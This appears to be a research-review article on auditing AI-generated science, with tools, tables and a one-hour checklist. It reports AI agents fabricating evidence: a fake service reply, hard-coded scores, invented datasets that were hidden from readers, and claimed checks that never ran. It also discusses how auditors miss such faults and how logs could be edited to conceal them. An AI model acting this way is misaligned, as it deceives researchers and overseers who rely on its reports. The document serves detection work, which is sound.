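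In another task, Kimi noticed a sudden jump in flame speed measurements that conflicted with the expected physics. It split the data at the jump, fitted a curve that explained 99.9% of the variation in one part, and presented the jump as evidence of two kinds of combustion. It never considered measurement error, but it may still have believed its explanation.

False evidence is the best reason to suspect deliberate deception. When Qwen 3.5 had no access key for the online service, it wrote a fake reply with a realistic message number and usage figures, then reported its analysis as if the service had responded. Similarly, Kimi cited a "literature correlation" for a centrifuge speed it had invented. But genuine replies contain message numbers, so Qwen may have included one only because it was imitating the usual format.

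A model's confession, denial or innocent explanation is poor evidence of its intent. Claude wrote "I cheated!" to Schwartz after he had spent hours debugging its code, but he also found that its answers tended to match what he seemed to want. *Beyond fabrication* cites studies showing that the reasoning a model gives may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Reviewers can learn more by changing the instructions and running the task again. When Yang and colleagues stopped pressing the models to finish, the models invented data about as often but rarely hid it. The pressure may have caused the earlier concealment, or the models may have been following the instruction not to report failure.

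## What reviewers find with the code, data and logs

An auditor starts with a claim in the paper and traces it back to what produced it. If an AI assistant reports 84.3% accuracy on a test set of 10,000 items, for example, the auditor finds the script that calculated the score, checks which data it loaded and whether it followed the method in the paper, and compares its output with the reported number.

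### How FabScore checks a paper

FabScore, the tool built by Chen and colleagues, gives this job to an AI coding agent, which works in four stages:

1. List every figure, and every number in the tables and results section, as a separate claim.
2. Read the code and any saved output, and settle the claims that these already confirm or contradict.
3. Run the experiments behind the claims that reading can't settle.
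4. Give each claim one of six verdicts.

The verdicts are:

- Verified: the code or a run supports the claim.
- Data fabrication: the code uses different data from those in the paper.
- Experiment fabrication: the code follows a different procedure.
- Result fabrication: the code produces a different number.
- No code files: nothing in the files could have produced the claim.
- Insufficient evidence: some relevant files exist, but they don't settle the matter.

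If a claim fails in several ways, FabScore records the earliest failure, so wrong data take priority over a wrong procedure.

One paper submitted to the Agents4Science conference claimed that a new method for finding anomalies in changing networks improved the F1 score by 15–30% on real datasets. The code contained no such comparison. Instead, someone or something had typed in the scores:

`f1_scores = … [0.85, 0.72, 0.68, 0.65]  # Our Method`

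The code also included the comment "For demonstration, creating synthetic data". Readers of the paper could not see either line, but both were hard to miss in the script.

Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 144 AI-generated papers containing 6,978 claims. It verified half of the claims, could not check 28.8% and classified 21.2% as fabricated.

| Source of papers | Papers | Claims verified | Claims it couldn't check | Claims fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
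|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers look much better than the rejected ones, partly because FabScore couldn't check two thirds of the accepted papers' claims. Of the claims it could check, 37% in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones were fabricated. FabScore also covered only the 27 accepted papers with code available. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, according to *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, so the other 21 accepted papers had no code to audit.

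About a quarter of the experiment fabrications were formulas or measures that the AI system had programmed incorrectly.

### How many fabrications FabScore misses

Six people with experience in AI research checked FabScore's flags on 30 of the papers, with two people judging each flag. They confirmed 142 of the 144 flags (98.6%). They could see FabScore's explanation for each flag, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

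They did not search the papers for fabrications that FabScore had missed, because this would have taken too much work. Its recall, or sensitivity, is therefore unknown. However, Chen and colleagues also tried a different coding agent on the same 30 papers, which gives a rough upper limit on recall. The 98.6% figure comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex raised more false alarms, but the experts confirmed 270 of its 337 flags. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code found 142 of at least 270 fabrications, or no more than 53%. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full set of papers, so the true share of fabricated claims is probably higher than 21.2%.

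The conference's AI reviewers noticed far less, raising concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 claims that FabScore flagged in the 38 Agents4Science papers with fabrications. They questioned about half of the claims based on the wrong data, but only a tenth of those where the described procedure differed from the code. Of the 49 reviews that caught something, 63.3% relied on contradictions within the paper and 4.1% on a mismatch between the paper and the code. These figures are approximate because a language model decided whether each review covered each claim.

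How much fabrication an auditor should expect depends heavily on which model did the research. *Beyond fabrication* reanalysed a benchmark in which nine agents made 15 submissions each, and only 21 of the 135 passed the integrity test. One OpenAI agent, astra-6, produced 11 of the 21, while six agents produced none. Astra-6's other four submissions failed, although it passed 97.8% of the individual integrity checks.

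### Testing AI scientists on a task with known limits

An auditor's misses are easier to measure when the faults are known in advance. Luo and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a task for this purpose. An AI system receives strings of symbols, each with a shape and a colour, and must train a model to recognise the strings that obey a hidden rule. Because the task was artificial, the researchers could set its difficulty, corrupt its labels and invent new measures of success. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four faults.

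One fault was choosing easy datasets for the tests. The systems could pick from 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. Easy datasets made up 18.0% of The AI Scientist v2's choices when it didn't have the best existing scores, and 47.1% when it did. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets and usually took one of the first four on the list, whatever they were.

Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage by corrupting enough labels that a model not trained on the test data would have an expected score of at most 80% or 70%. Five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported higher scores, and three of those reported 100%. In these five runs, the system had replaced the dataset with a smaller or invented one rather than trained on the test data.

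Agent Laboratory also changed the data without disclosing it in two of its 20 runs, but only one of these scores exceeded the limit. In the other run, it invented a dataset to save time and reported a score of 66%, below the 70% limit. That score looked ordinary, and the researchers discovered the substitution by reading the system's records.

Records can also clear a system of suspicion. Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. They then corrupted labels so that one measure would come out lower. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. In ten of those runs the shape measure gave the higher score, so a reader of those papers might have suspected selective reporting. But the system also reported it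 in the ten runs where it gave the lower score, and the logs showed that the system had chosen it while planning, before it had any results.

The last fault was choosing a project by its test score. When the researchers reversed the test scores, the share of trials in which The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the best training and validation results fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. For Agent Laboratory, it fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. In both systems, the component that makes the choice can see the test scores, so this fault is part of the design.

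### Detection with and without the records

Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of which had the fault. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the projects from the paper alone, and also from the paper, logs and code together. No human auditors took part, so the results don't show how well people would use the same records.

| Fault | Caught from paper alone | False alarms from paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
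|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable test dataset | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51.4% of the time from the paper alone, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74.0% with the logs and code, and the improvement was largest for data leakage.

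The auditor was told which fault to look for and given written rules for recognising it, help that a reviewer would not normally have. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, including the data leakage, and edited the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally could be easier or harder to find.

The paper's statistics also contain a small inconsistency. Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements in accuracy. But with 200 projects per condition, the published accuracies for unsuitable datasets (57.5% and 72.5%) give a p-value of about 0.002. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for it is much weaker than reported.

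### Faults that survive an audit

*ScientistOne* audited 15 papers from each of five automated research systems, using both reruns and code reading. It could compare scores for only 12 of the 15.

| System | Scores that a rerun reproduced | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
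| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

DeepScientist's scores were nearly all reproducible, but two thirds of its papers described a method that differed from the code. A reviewer who only reran the programs would have thought it one of the most reliable systems. ScientistOne ranked first in this audit, but its developers designed the audit, so someone else needs to confirm that result. Not every mismatch made the work look better, since one paper reported a score 4.7% lower than the rerun gave.

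Even complete records can be hard to use. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted false figures in AI-written reports and asked language-model auditors to find them using the records of the work. One report gave the coverage of a wavelength band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. The correct figure was in the records, but the dataset summary only pointed to the file containing it, and three of the six auditors missed the error.

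Repeated reading also has limits. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested language models from two families on 81 faulty pieces of scientific code. Seven of them went undetected in all 16 readings in one version of the test, and 19 did in the other. Any auditor, human or automated, may have had little chance of catching most of these, because the written description left unclear what the code should do.

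Auditors can also raise false alarms because their knowledge is out of date. Claude Code wrote Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on the BadScientist study of invented papers and rated the submission high risk. It correctly noted that the files contained a link to an anonymous website instead of results, and no code to calculate the published acceptance rates. But it also claimed that GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 did not exist, and listed this as a critical problem. OpenAI had released all four by the time of the audit in October 2025, but the auditor was relying on information "as of January 2025".

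### Experts reviewing work on their own questions

Auditing the numbers doesn't establish that an experiment was worth doing or that it supports the conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues asked experts to make that judgement about the agents' two papers. The experts had spent months researching the same unpublished questions, and they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

David Africa, who reviewed a paper on the personas that language models adopt, called the methods "bizarre". The other paper was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few of a model's internal signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would work.

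The agents had supplied code for every result, so both papers might well have passed an audit of their numbers. The problem was what the agents had chosen to measure, since they relied mainly on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Only someone who knew the research question could see how much this weakened the conclusions. AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight.

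The logs contained five cases in which a subagent, a helper to which the main agent had delegated work, invented or misreported a finding. The main agent had instructions to check its helpers' work and caught all five, so none reached the final papers. A reviewer who finds an invented number in a log therefore needs to check whether the paper uses it.

The experts may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had their own preferred approaches. This kind of review also takes days per paper, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues studied only two.

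### People working with and without AI

*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on published social science, in which 288 researchers worked in 103 randomly assigned teams. Some teams had no AI, some used it as an assistant, and some gave an AI minimal guidance while it did the checking.

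Teams with an AI assistant reproduced results about as often as teams without one, and both did far better than the AI-led teams. But the teams without AI found the most major errors. Teams with an assistant found fewer, possibly because people became less watchful when they had an AI to rely on, the risk that Kahneman and Klein described. The assisted teams still found 0.4 more major errors per team than the AI-led ones. The later version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), reports that AI on its own reproduced results 37% of the time and suggests that it could still be useful where nobody can afford a human check.

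The teams did this work before 2025, and AI models have improved greatly since. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent reproduced 77.4% of the individual claims in 20 published studies based on SEER, a US cancer database. The two rates aren't directly comparable, and a higher reproduction rate doesn't show that AI assistance now helps people find more errors.

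One clear advantage of AI reviewers is that they read code that human reviewers tend to skip. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist said a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to discover a fault that an AI had found. If the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. But some of the scientists had trouble confirming such findings. One used Claude Code to check them, and another was unsure because they hadn't read all the code.

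### What deeper checking costs

A full replication by people takes a lot of time. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), a human team spent about 45 hours replicating a 1996 sociology study. An AI system did about as well, and better on some of the tables. The team found key details of the original paper unclear, so they risked adjusting their analysis until it matched the published numbers. An AI assistant that knows the expected answer could adjust its analysis in the same way.

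*AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates from three case studies that an AI coding agent reduced researchers' effort by a factor of four to six, for about $34 in model fees. In the genomics case study, the researchers could not check every conclusion because some data were missing. They judged that better-organised files would have helped more than a better model.

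The larger burden is often the time people spend checking what the machine flags. The pipeline for the cancer studies examined 579 findings that it had fully reproduced and sent 55 of them to experts because other reasonable analyses might change them. The experts looked at ten and found one that might matter. At that rate, the 55 would include five or six such cases, but ten is too few for a reliable estimate.

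Automatic code checks can also waste reviewers' time with false warnings. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes a program that looks for methodological mistakes in scientific code. It was 97.7% accurate on test files written for the purpose but only 62% on code from published papers. Only 11% of its warnings about how researchers had trained their models were correct. Another AI model judged which warnings were correct, so these figures are uncertain.

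Logs are usually too long to read in full. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read 15,000 words in an hour, and an agent that works for several days can produce many times that. Reviewers therefore have to search the log or ask a language model to scan it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this, but notes that the field still has no standard approach.

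### Whether reviewers can rely on the logs

A log can contain both a model's account of its work and the output of the programs it ran, but only the output is good evidence that something happened. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* searched models' answers for claims that a computation had run. Only ten of the 26 matches were fabrications, so a match alone doesn't prove fabrication. The search could also miss false claims with unusual wording.

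*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which the code and log revealed an unsupported claim. DeepSeek V4 Pro reported checking its analysis of two historical texts by cataloguing 30 statements in one and 14 in the other. The code contained no catalogue, only about 20 scores that the model had assigned itself. The word "robustness" appeared in the log only four times, each while the model was drafting the report. A language model that graded the report without checking the code gave it full marks.

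Anyone with permission can also edit the logs. Luo and colleagues edited theirs to match the faults they had planted, and an assistant could edit its log to hide a fault. It is safest to have a separate program record every command and output where the assistant can't alter the record. Even then, the log covers only what happened inside that system, so it can't show whether a data file was genuine when it arrived.

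### What to check in the first hour

FabScore's results suggest where a reviewer with little time should look. Of the 1,479 fabricated claims it found, about 40% involved hard-coded or simulated values or invented data. Another 12% were numbers that conflicted with saved output. Looking for these problems first would therefore cover about half of the fabricated claims. A reasonable way to spend an hour is:

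1. Find the code behind the paper's main result and follow the calculation back to the data (25 minutes). Look for typed-in scores, random numbers and substitute datasets. If the code is missing, ask for it before going further.
2. Compare the main numbers with the saved output (10 minutes). Make sure that each comes from the right model, dataset and measure, because *Beyond fabrication* found that most unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong place.
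3. Count the test items that the program actually used (10 minutes). In the leakage test by Luo and colleagues, seven of the 40 runs used only part of the data or made up new data.
4. Count the runs in the log and find out how the assistant chose the one it reported (10 minutes). The language model auditor caught only 32% of such selection from the paper, but 67% with the logs and code.
5. Search the log for each extra check that the paper mentions (5 minutes).

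The times are only a suggestion, since none of these studies tested reviewers with a one-hour limit. A program such as the one in *VeriLoop* can speed up the first step by searching for suspicious patterns without running the code. It looks for hard-coded scores and for functions that are meant to calculate a measure but that the code never calls.

The best order for checking may also change as AI systems improve. FabScore found few fabrications in papers by FARS, the newest system it tested, and all of them were reported numbers that didn't match the results of the code. For work by similar systems, it may be better to start with the saved output.

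A rerun can usually wait until after the hour, unless it takes only a few minutes, because it won't expose a typed-in score.
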